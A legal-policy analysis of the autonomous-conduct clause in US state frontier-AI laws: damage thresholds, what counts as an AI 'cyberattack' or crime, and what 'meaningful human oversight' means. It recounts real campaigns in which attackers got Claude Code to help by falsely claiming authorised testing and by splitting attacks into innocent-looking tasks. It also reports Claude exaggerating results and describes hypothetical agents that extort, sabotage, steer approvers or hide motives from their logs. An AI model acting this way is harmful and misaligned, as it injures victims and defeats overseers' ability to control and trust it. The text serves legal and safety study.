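In February 2024, criminals used ransomware to lock the systems of Change Healthcare, which handles payments and prescription claims for much of the American health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom and reported a total cost of about $3.1 billion for the year, roughly $2.2 billion of it for the direct response and the rest for lost business. The response costs alone exceed the limit, but they included extra medical spending as well as work on computer systems, so it is unclear how much of the money went to repairing damaged property.

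The FBI said North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, and the staff unknowingly approved the theft. Bybit was the only victim, and almost all of the loss was stolen property.

Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks by cost, estimated the loss to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). Most of the loss came from lost production at the company and its suppliers.

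The table shows whether each attack would exceed $1 billion on three readings of the statutory words, each wider than the one before.

| Attack | Estimated loss | Property destroyed or taken, including ransom | Plus repair costs | Plus lost business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (2017) | More than $10 billion | Unclear | Probably over | Over |
| Change Healthcare (2024) | $3.1 billion | Probably under | Possibly over | Over |
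| Bybit (2025) | $1.5 billion | Over | Over | Over |
| Jaguar Land Rover (2025) | $2.5 billion | Probably under | Probably under | Over |

Only the Bybit theft clearly meets the definition on every reading. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost more but might not meet it at all. The definition seems to cover large thefts more reliably than large disruptions, even though SB 1047 had singled out attacks on critical infrastructure.

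A disruption can also qualify by causing deaths or serious injuries, but these are hard to trace to an attack. In June 2024, for example, ransomware halted blood testing for several London hospitals. About a year passed before one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

### Severity and expected harm

The $1 billion figure is a severity threshold, which an incident passes if it is large enough. An expected-harm threshold instead applies to the sum of all possible harms, with the size of each multiplied by how often it is likely to happen. Many small harms can then outweigh a rare large one.

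*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) applies the second method to ten kinds of cyberattack that people carry out with a model's help. It calculates the baseline risk, without the model, by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average loss per success. It then estimates how much risk the model would add, using the example of a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

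| | Ransomware against large companies | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without the model | 50,000 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 10% |
| Average loss per success | $4 million | $3 billion |
| **Baseline harm per year** | **$100 billion** | **$18 billion** |
| Extra attempts with the model | 5,000 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60% | 0.2% |
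| Extra successes per year | 3,000 | 0.0024 |
| **Harm added per year** | **$12 billion** | **$7.2 million** |

The baseline for ransomware is 25,000 successful attacks a year at $4 million each, or $100 billion in total harm. The model adds 3,000 attacks, which raises the total by $12 billion to $112 billion. An average attack reaches only 0.4 percent of the statutory limit, so a severity threshold would count none of the $12 billion.

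An average successful attack on infrastructure costs three times the limit. But the model adds only about one attempt a year, because Anterola and colleagues assumed that it mainly draws in less skilled attackers, most of whom fail. This leads to one extra success roughly every 400 years. Averaged over time, the harm is less than a thousandth of the figure for ransomware. Yet of the two, only infrastructure attacks could be a catastrophic risk under the state laws, and only if such a small chance is "material".

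Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. Only about $10 million of that comes from the two kinds in which the average successful attack costs more than $1 billion. That figure probably understates the harm from extreme cases, because kinds of attack with lower averages can include them too. NotPetya, for example, spread through a software supplier, and the calculation uses an average loss of $500 million for attacks of that kind.

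The dollar amounts are only illustrations. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and fitted the baseline to an outside estimate of global cybercrime losses, which ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They did not count the benefit to defenders who use the same model. They modelled AI-assisted human attackers, whom the autonomous-conduct clause does not cover. They put the added harm close to zero for a model that only its developer uses, but that estimate is of little use for judging an agent that breaks out of the developer's network.

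Still, the calculation shows that $1 billion can be a lax or a strict standard, depending on what it measures. A $1 billion limit on one incident leaves out nearly all cybercrime, while the same limit on the harm a model adds in a year would require safeguards to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues used $1 billion as a reference point for the yearly added harm and did not claim that any single incident would reach the statutory limit.

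The two methods also differ in whether they count harm that would have happened anyway. If an agent carries out an attack that a human gang would otherwise have carried out with the same damage, the model adds no expected harm. Under the state laws, the agent's attack still counts in full if it is large enough.

### The exclusions

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if a substantially similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. For example, if a security researcher publishes working code that exploits a flaw in a common email server, and a model later explains that code to a user, the risk from the explanation doesn't count. A developer can't rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer, because the chatbot itself runs on a foundation model.

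The exclusion covers only information, so it matters more for the weapons scenario than for the autonomous-conduct clause. If an agent uses the published code to break into ten thousand email servers, the harm comes from what the agent did, so the code being public shouldn't help the developer.

The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, might use an agent to wipe the servers of a foreign ransomware gang. If the operation is lawful, the risk of such damage is not a catastrophic risk, however large the damage. The exclusion does not cover state police or foreign governments. It might not apply if the agent went beyond its orders and wiped a hospital's servers, since the government would have to show that this was lawful too.

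The third exclusion applies to harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a company's agent sorts customer emails on the same server as a faulty backup program, and the backup program deletes $2 billion worth of records. The exclusion would apply because the agent played no part in the loss. It would not apply if the agent had picked a target and run an ordinary password-cracking program against it, because the agent would have directed the attack. This exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it gives developers a clear sentence to cite.

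### Whether the threshold is too high

One argument for a high threshold is that other laws already deal with smaller harms. A theft of $2 million is a matter for the police and the civil courts, whether or not software carried it out. If developers had to assess every crime their models might commit, they would give less attention to the few risks that could kill dozens of people.

A severity threshold is also harder to manipulate than an expected-harm threshold. To apply an expected-harm threshold, a developer and a regulator would have to agree on the number of attempts, the success rate and the average loss, and a developer could choose the inputs that suit it. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, changing only the baseline moves the harm added by public access from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Under the state laws, a developer has to judge only whether one plausible incident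 could reach the severity threshold and whether the chance of it is material.

Researchers have begun to use the same figures. Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center defined a major AI-enabled terrorism incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they chose these thresholds because frontier AI laws already used them. Using the same thresholds makes the research easier to compare with the law, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

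The main argument against the threshold is that it tests single incidents, while the danger peculiar to autonomous attackers may well be a very large number of medium-sized losses. Copies of a model can attack thousands of companies at once, more than a human gang could rob in a year.

A dollar limit also favours wealthy victims. An agent that destroyed the records of 500 small clinics, costing each $1 million, would reach only half the limit even if the courts treated the attacks as one incident. The theft from Bybit exceeded the limit with a single victim.

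Supporters can reply that the definition concerns risks as well as past losses, so a small incident can reveal a large risk. If an agent steals $10,000 through a flaw in a bank's payment system, and the same flaw would have let it take $3 billion, the developer has learned of a possible catastrophic risk and should assess it. This is a good answer for near misses, but not for the thousand thefts of $2 million, none of which could have grown to $1 billion.

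Legislators could close that gap and keep the same figure by adding up the losses from linked incidents involving the same model. The "course of conduct" wording that California dropped in 2025 might have done roughly this.

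## What counts as a cyberattack or a crime when no human commits it

In the autonomous-conduct clause, the words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" come after "cyberattack or", so they apply only to the four crimes. A court therefore has to imagine a human in the model's place to decide whether the model committed theft, but it only needs to know what "cyberattack" means to decide whether the model carried one out.

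### The meaning of "cyberattack"

None of the three acts defines the word. New York may be the first state to get an official definition, because its act includes a section on rulemaking.

Courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, often consulting a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines a cyberattack as an attempt to gain illegal access to a computer "for the purpose of causing damage or harm". A definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology doesn't require access. It covers attacks through cyberspace for the purpose of disrupting or controlling computer systems, corrupting data or stealing controlled information. A flood of traffic that makes a website unreachable would qualify under this definition, even if the attacker never gains access to a computer.

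Both definitions refer to a purpose, so a court that adopted either one in full would have to decide what purpose a piece of software had. Legislators dealt with that difficulty for the crimes by asking whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, but they didn't do the same for cyberattacks. They may have assumed that anyone can recognize a cyberattack from what the software does.

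### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A court could also borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It protects nearly every computer connected to the internet and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Its main offences require both an act and a mental element of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

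| Outward act | Mental element |
|---|---|
| Accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond what is authorized, and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| Gaining such access to further a fraud, and obtaining something of value | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| Sending code or commands that damage a computer without authorization | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage | Intentional access and reckless damage |
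| Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intentional access only |

Congress wrote these requirements for human actors. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, according to an analysis on Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' commentary.

The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He said he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required only that he intended the unauthorized access. The program spread without further direction, but Morris had released it to get into other people's computers. When an AI agent picks its own target, there may be no human who intended the access.

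In applying the state laws, a court could define a cyberattack by the acts the CFAA prohibits, without its mental-state requirements. A cyberattack would then be any unauthorized access to a computer, or any unauthorized damage to a computer or its data. This definition is broader than ordinary usage, since an employee who opens a forbidden folder may violate the CFAA, but people wouldn't ordinarily call that a cyberattack. The $1 billion threshold would exclude most such cases.

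The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" weakly supports a definition of cyberattack that doesn't depend on guilt. If only illegal acts could be cyberattacks, there would be less need to exclude a lawful military hacking operation. The support is weak because the same exclusion applies to the weapons scenario.

### Three borderline cases

An agent might scan an electricity company's network by sending connection requests to every address on it and recording which machines answer. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that a scan of a county government's network did not violate the CFAA, because it had not impaired the network. In ordinary language, a scan is at most preparation for an attack.

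Some old industrial controllers crash when a scanner contacts them. If an AI agent's scan crashed a company's controllers and blacked out a city, the agent would have damaged the company's computers without authorization. That would be a cyberattack if only outward acts mattered. Most people would call it an accident, and a court would probably agree, however large the blackout.

An AI agent might find a folder that a hospital group has left on the internet without a password and copy millions of patient records. It is unsettled whether a human who did this would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to websites open to everyone. But in 2012, a New Jersey jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer over the collection of about 114,000 email addresses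 from an AT&T server that did not require a password. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, and it did not decide whether collecting the addresses violated the CFAA.

In everyday speech, the hospital group has had a data leak. The case is much easier to classify if the agent finds an administrator's password in the folder and uses it to log in to the payment system.

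**A penetration test that goes too far.** In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. Suppose the contract covers twenty servers. On one of them, the testers' agent finds a password for a supplier's network, logs in and shuts down several machines to prove that it can. The company that ordered the test had no power to permit this, so the access was unauthorized. A human tester who knew whose machines they were would have committed an offence under the CFAA.

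A court that followed the dictionary definition and required a harmful purpose might have to conclude, oddly, that no cyberattack took place, because the agent's purpose was to find weaknesses. Such cases are realistic, since Mondaq reported that the breaches OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began in cybersecurity tests.

A definition in the middle would handle all three cases. It would require the agent's actions to be directed at getting into or disrupting a system without authorization, but not at causing harm. It would cover the login to the supplier's network but not the accidental blackout. Investigators could usually tell what the actions were directed at from the commands the agent ran.

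### Why the crimes need an imaginary human

For the four crimes, the difficulty is the mental element. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's conduct counts if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human committed it.
2. These crimes require a mental element as well as an outward act.
3. A model may have no mental state that the law recognizes.
4. So the conduct may count only if a court supplies the mental element by imagining a human who has one.
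5. The clause does not specify what this human wants or knows.

The second premise is standard criminal law. Murder generally requires an intent to kill or an extreme disregard for life, extortion requires an intent to obtain something through force or fear, and theft requires an intent to deprive the owner of property. In August 2020, Citibank employees accidentally sent almost $900 million of the bank's own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Because the transfer was a mistake, it was not theft, and it would not have been theft if an agent had made the same mistake.

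Legal scholars disagree mainly about the third premise. Criminal codes address people, typically with phrases like "Whoever kills another person", as Sachoulidou points out in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024). The state laws get around that wording, but they still need a source for the mental element.

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models:

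- **Perpetration via another:** the AI system is an innocent instrument, like a child whom an adult sends to steal, and the human behind it is the criminal. This model assumes no human attributes in the system, as Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains.
- **Natural probable consequence:** a programmer or user who did not intend the crime is liable if it was a foreseeable result of what they did.
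- **Direct liability:** the system itself is liable if its conduct meets both the outward and the mental requirements of the crime.

The case for holding AI systems directly liable is that the law can treat knowledge as taking in and processing facts, and intent as acting towards an aim. Software can arguably do both. Hallevy later conceded that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on AI systems yet, but called such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

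Critics reply that punishment presupposes blame, and that blaming software makes no sense. This is a good argument against putting an AI system on trial, but a weak one against the autonomous-conduct clause, under which nobody is convicted of the crime. The clause depends only on the part of Hallevy's argument about the elements of the crime, not the part about liability.

*Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the research, describes market simulations in which trading software learned by trial and error to mislead other traders by placing orders it would never carry out. This is called spoofing, and it is a crime when a person places the orders intending from the start to cancel them. The programmers may never have intended it, though, and a court may not accept that the software intended anything, so King and colleagues worried that nobody could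 be held liable in such cases. One could reply that the software kept using the tactic because misleading other traders was profitable, which is close to what intending something means in practice.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar view of intention. The paper argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, which requires some way to tell when an agent has broken it. It describes an intention as largely a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. An agent could have such a disposition without any inner experience. The paper also notes that courts attribute mental states to corporations because this is useful, despite philosophical objections.

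The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin hold that AI systems lack intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that the law may not need to settle that question. For example, they argued, society cares more about whether AI agents make harmful false statements in business than about whether the agents are morally to blame for them.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compared this with a category of entities in Spanish law that lack legal personality. The state laws place duties only on developers, but applying them still requires a method for judging an agent's conduct by the standards of criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several such methods without choosing one.

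### One extortion, three readings

The imaginary human could have the model's apparent goals, its information, or only its outward conduct. The choice makes no difference in an easy case, such as one that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. A criminal gang tells an agent to find people who have just made money in cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old, works out who he is and threatens to humiliate him in front of everyone he knows. He pays $90,000. The goal is clear from the gang's instructions, the agent has all the relevant information, and its messages are plainly threats.

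Cases in which nobody asked for a crime are harder. Suppose a trading firm leaves an agent to recover $1.2 billion that the firm says a cryptocurrency exchange owes it. Over a weekend, the agent emails the exchange's chief executive and asks for payment by Monday. It attaches an internal memo showing that the exchange has hidden losses from its customers, and adds that the memo will go to the regulator on Monday. The chief executive pays. Nobody at the trading firm had read the email, and the exchange turns out to have owed nothing.

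In California, extortion includes obtaining property from someone who agrees to hand it over because of a threat to expose a secret. Whether the email amounts to extortion depends on how one reads the law and on what the agent's records show.

| What the agent's records show | Human with the model's apparent goals | Human with the model's information | Human with the same outward conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
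| A plan to use the memo as pressure | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Two separate tasks merged into one email: a payment reminder, and a notice required by the firm's own compliance rules | Not extortion | Probably extortion | Extortion |
| The same two tasks, with the memo wrongly filed among published documents | Not extortion | Probably not extortion | Extortion |

**The model's apparent goals.** A court would look for the agent's goals in its instructions, its training and its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write before they act). If the agent combined the two tasks without planning to frighten the chief executive, a human who did the same with the same goals would have been clumsy but would not have committed a crime.

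This reading depends heavily on the quality of the records. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, so a record without guilty thoughts proves little. The reading could also give developers an incentive to train models to leave their motives out of the log, because fewer incidents would then count as crimes.

For cases where the mental element can't be established, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested treating an agent as having committed an offence if it performed the outward act and a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. Anything fed into the model while it was running could count as known to it. A reasonable person who had read the memo would expect an email mentioning it to frighten the chief executive into paying, whatever the email was for. If the memo was filed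 as a published document, the same person might not see any threat in mentioning it.

The weakness of this test is that expecting someone to be afraid isn't the same as using their fear to get money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged the difference and proposed marking such offences with an asterisk to distinguish them from the real crimes, but the state laws refer to the crimes themselves.

If the test considers only outward conduct, the court imagines a person who sent the same email and took the money, and infers that person's intent as a jury would. An email that combines a demand for $1.2 billion, a damaging secret and a deadline looks like extortion, so all three versions count as crimes.

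The wording of the clause favours this last reading, because the imaginary human takes over only "the conduct" from the model. It is also the only reading that a developer can easily apply in advance. Developers have to assess catastrophic risk before any incident has happened, when they have no records to examine. They can predict that an agent might send threatening demands, but they can hardly predict what the agent's log would contain at the time.

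The main objection is that an innocent person might have sent the same email, and innocent conduct would not "constitute the crime" of extortion. A court could start from the outward conduct and let the developer produce evidence that a human in the same position would have been innocent. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended something similar for difficult cases, with judges or juries weighing an agent's instructions, reasoning and circumstances together. If the court got it wrong, the developer would have to report an incident, or might pay a penalty for not having reported it, but nobody would go to prison for extortion.

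### The four crimes and the ones left out

The three acts name the four crimes but do not define them or specify whose criminal law applies. This could change the result for assault. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone by a person able to do it, whether or not it succeeds. In New York, it generally requires an actual injury, which can be caused recklessly. In Illinois, it means making someone reasonably fear physical contact, and the contact itself is a separate crime, battery. If an agent in control of warehouse robots injured 60 workers without warning, this would probably fit New York's definition but might not fit Illinois's.

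Courts could avoid this problem by using a common meaning. In *Taylor v. United States* (1990), the US Supreme Court read "burglary" in a federal law that did not define it, and chose the generic sense used by most states. But state courts may prefer their own penal codes, in which case the same words would have different meanings in the three states.

Manslaughter is not one of the four listed crimes. If an agent running a hospital's oxygen supply cut it off and 60 patients died, the classification would again depend on the mental element. A human who knew the danger and ignored it might be guilty of murder, but one who carelessly misread a gauge would be guilty of manslaughter at most, so the agent's equivalent conduct would not qualify as a listed crime. The deaths could still count if the agent had broken into the system, because that would be a cyberattack.

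**Arson and kidnapping** are missing too, but this excludes fewer cases than it seems to. In all three states, a death caused during arson or kidnapping can be murder even if nobody meant to kill. If an agent took control of self-driving cars, locked the passengers in and demanded a ransom, the demand would be extortion and the takeover would probably be a cyberattack. Even if kidnapping were listed, it would not meet the threshold without deaths, serious injuries or a very large loss.

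**Sabotage** leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a battery plant, and the agent deliberately overcharges the batteries until the plant burns down, causing a $1.5 billion loss. Nobody is hurt, and the agent takes nothing. It already has access to the controls, so it doesn't break in. Under the CFAA, a person who is allowed to use a computer can still commit an offence by deliberately damaging it. A court that followed this approach could call the agent's commands a cyberattack, but a court that used Merriam-Webster's definition, which requires illegal access, could not. The evasion clause might apply instead if the agent had escaped its user's control.

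Fraud counts only when it amounts to theft. An agent that poses as a supplier and persuades a company to pay $1.2 billion into the wrong account would be covered as "theft by false pretense". Spoofing might not be, because the deceived traders buy or sell in a market and do not hand their property to the deceiver in the usual way. Spreading a false rumour that set off a bank run could do far more damage, but it would not be any of the four crimes unless the agent used the rumour to obtain someone's property.

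**Paying a person to commit the act** should not take an agent outside the clause. In all three states, a human who hires a killer is guilty of murder if the killing takes place, so the imaginary human would be too. SB 1047 expressly mentioned soliciting and aiding a crime and the enacted laws do not, but this general rule makes the omission less important. The result is the same if the person does not know about the crime, such as a courier who delivers a bomb in a sealed parcel. In Hallevy's model of perpetration via another, a guilty human uses a machine as an innocent instrument. Here, the courier is the innocent instrument and the machine takes the place of the guilty human.

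A hired killer who knows the plan is a human taking part in the crime, so the developer could argue that there was human "intervention" and that the model therefore did not act alone.

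## What "no meaningful human oversight" means

The autonomous-conduct clause requires the model to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". None of the three acts defines these words, so the definitions do not settle whether a hired killer "intervenes" when he knows the plan and takes part in the agent's crime, but only follows the agent's orders and does not check or direct it.

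### Three kinds of involvement

In ordinary use, "supervision," "oversight" and "intervention" overlap, but they suggest different levels of involvement in the work. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends wire transfers. A clerk who watches the transfers and tells the agent what to do next supervises it. A compliance officer who checks a sample of the records every evening exercises oversight. An engineer who cuts the connection when an alarm sounds intervenes. The hired killer does none of these things, so a court would probably find that the agent acted without meaningful human involvement.

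The word "no" applies to the whole list, so any one of the three is enough to take the conduct outside the clause. A summary that keeps only one noun can therefore change which conduct is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum refers to conduct "without meaningful human intervention", which would include an agent whose supervisor read and agreed with every command and never had to intervene. The statutes exclude this case because the supervisor was paying attention. Goodwin keeps only "oversight", which is less misleading because the word is broader.

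"Meaningful" probably applies to all three nouns. Courts usually read an adjective at the head of a list that way, as with the Fourth Amendment's "unreasonable searches and seizures". Plugging in an agent's laptop when the battery runs low is intervention in a sense, but it isn't meaningful intervention.

An intervention can also come too late to count as meaningful oversight. If the bank's agent drains accounts for nine hours before the engineer cuts the connection, a court should reject any argument by the developer that a human intervened, because nine hours of theft took place with nobody involved. Accepting it would exclude from the definition any attack that somebody eventually stopped.

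### Autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act

Diplomats and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about a similar phrase, "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. Governments discussed the idea at UN meetings in Geneva for years without agreeing on a definition. The US Department of Defense uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

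Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more detailed. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much;
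- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires companies to provide for human oversight. In the state laws' autonomous-conduct clause, the absence of oversight is instead part of the description of a danger that developers must assess and disclose.

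A second and more important difference is the overseer's purpose. Under Article 14, it is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The state laws specify only that the overseer is "human". An extortionist who watches his agent closely to make sure that the victims pay is supervising it in the ordinary sense of the word.

A court could borrow the European idea and hold that oversight is meaningful only if it aims to prevent harm. The clause would then cover nearly every attack that a criminal directs. California's legislators seem unlikely to have meant this, because their September amendments took human-directed attacks out of the bill.

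### What an overseer needs

Together, the weapons debate and the European rules suggest four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge, time, authority and the ability to stop the system. Suppose a technician is watching an agent repair a hospital group's servers at night, and the agent starts logging in to a supplier's network.

The technician needs to see the logins, know that the network belongs to someone else, and have time to act. If the agent runs five commands a second, he can't read them all, and a summary written by the agent may leave out the logins. If company rules allow only a manager to halt the work and the manager is asleep, the technician lacks the authority to stop it. And if his stop button shuts down one copy of the agent while 200 others keep running, he can't stop the attack.

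If one of these conditions is not met, the others can be useless, so a court could reasonably require all four. It would not have to require perfection, since a technician who understands the work and can halt it has still overseen it even if they make an honest mistake.

### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

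The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with his preferred methods and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect to a company network from outside. It collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents.

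The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of using ransomware. Claude Code analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note for each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

Anthropic wrote that Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to enter a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. The company did not list the decisions the criminal made himself. Three months later, however, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the humans in such operations as "very much still in the loop".

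The August report includes a Claude Code session summary that Anthropic labelled as simulated. In it, the criminal had "disabled confirmations", meaning the agent's requests for permission before it acts. Because the summary is simulated, it is weak evidence of how the criminal actually worked.

Extortion is one of the four crimes in the autonomous-conduct clause, but on Anthropic's account a human directed this operation, so it doesn't count as conduct with "no meaningful human oversight". It was also far too small, because even if each of the 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total of $8.5 million would have been less than 1 percent of the statutory threshold.

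### GTG-1002

The November report covered a campaign in which humans did much less. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. In a web summary of the report, the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

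The operators built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Most of the attack tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers.

The table follows Anthropic's account of a typical attack. The times come from two examples in the report.

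| Stage | Claude's part | Human operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost none | Enter the target and persuade Claude to take part |
| Breaking in | 1 to 4 hours: scan systems, find a flaw, write and use code to exploit it | 2 to 10 minutes: review the findings and approve the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collect passwords, test them and map the systems they open | Review the passwords and authorise access to especially sensitive systems |
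| Taking data | 2 to 6 hours: search databases, copy records and sort them by value | 5 to 20 minutes: review the results and approve what to take |

Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second.

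That percentage is little help in deciding whether the operation had "no meaningful human oversight", because it measures only how much of the work humans did. Someone who did almost none of the work could still have made every important decision.

The four conditions are more useful. The operators had authority over the framework and could stop it. Claude waited for them at the main approval points, so the speed of its commands did not rush them. They had some knowledge, since they read its findings before letting it continue. They had good reason to read carefully, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented passwords that did not work. Human oversight can be meaningful even when an expert gives only a few minutes of attention, if it comes at the right moment.

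The executive summary of Anthropic's report refers to a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but later pages describe human supervision, human intervention at strategic junctures and human oversight at decision gates. A lawyer could quote either part, though the report's details support the later pages.

#### The doubts of outside researchers

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had overstated Claude's independence. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said that the operation looked like "a hybrid model" and that the 90 percent figure was hard to accept. She thought it was still difficult to chain complex phases of an attack without human validation. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many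 of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought the extent to which the AI directed the sequence was new and frightening.

Others complained that they could not check the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognize an intrusion. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted that outsiders still did not know "how often humans had to intervene". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else.

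Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). After Claude listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude moved on to the next step. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but said that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

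These doubts matter more for judging how capable Claude was than for the legal question. Even on Anthropic's account, humans approved the main steps, and if the critics are right, humans did more than Anthropic estimated. GTG-1002 therefore probably does not meet "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." It might well have met the July draft's "limited human intervention."

A single act within a supervised campaign could still lack meaningful human oversight. In Anthropic's example of data theft, the operator's review is the last step listed, after Claude has created a hidden account and downloaded the records. If Claude had also entered a hospital's network and wiped it before that review, without any operator approving or noticing, supervision of the campaign should not count as supervision of that act. The clause refers to "conduct", so a court could treat the wiping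 as separate conduct and find that no human oversaw it.

### The absent criminal and the careless approver

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to "steal as much cryptocurrency as you can" and goes on holiday. A week later the agent has taken $1.2 billion. The criminal wanted the theft and started it, but he didn't watch it, check it or step in. The clause describes how the model acts while it engages in the conduct, so an earlier instruction shouldn't count as oversight.

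The developer could reply that a detailed instruction amounts to direction. The reply is stronger if the criminal specified the exchange, the flaw and the account to receive the money, because he would have made the main decisions in advance. But he still could not have noticed if the agent robbed the wrong exchange. The argument that he had meaningful oversight is stronger if the agent sends progress reports to his phone and he answers them.

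Suppose an employee must approve each command before her company's agent runs it. She approves 400 commands in 20 minutes, or one every three seconds, and one of them starts an attack on another company. She had the authority to refuse and a button that would have worked, but she did not know what she was approving. If "meaningful" excludes any human oversight, it should exclude hers. Article 36 made the same point about the fire button.

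Developers would find that conclusion inconvenient, because people habitually click through requests. Some evidence also suggests that agents can steer people easily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. It is hard to tell how much the agent influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway.

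Courts will need a way to tell careful approval from habit. The time spent on each decision is one clue. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research suggest getting a better one by planting bad proposals among the agent's real ones and counting how many the human rejects. An employee who approves every planted proposal is not overseeing the agent. US airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

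### When AI models do the monitoring

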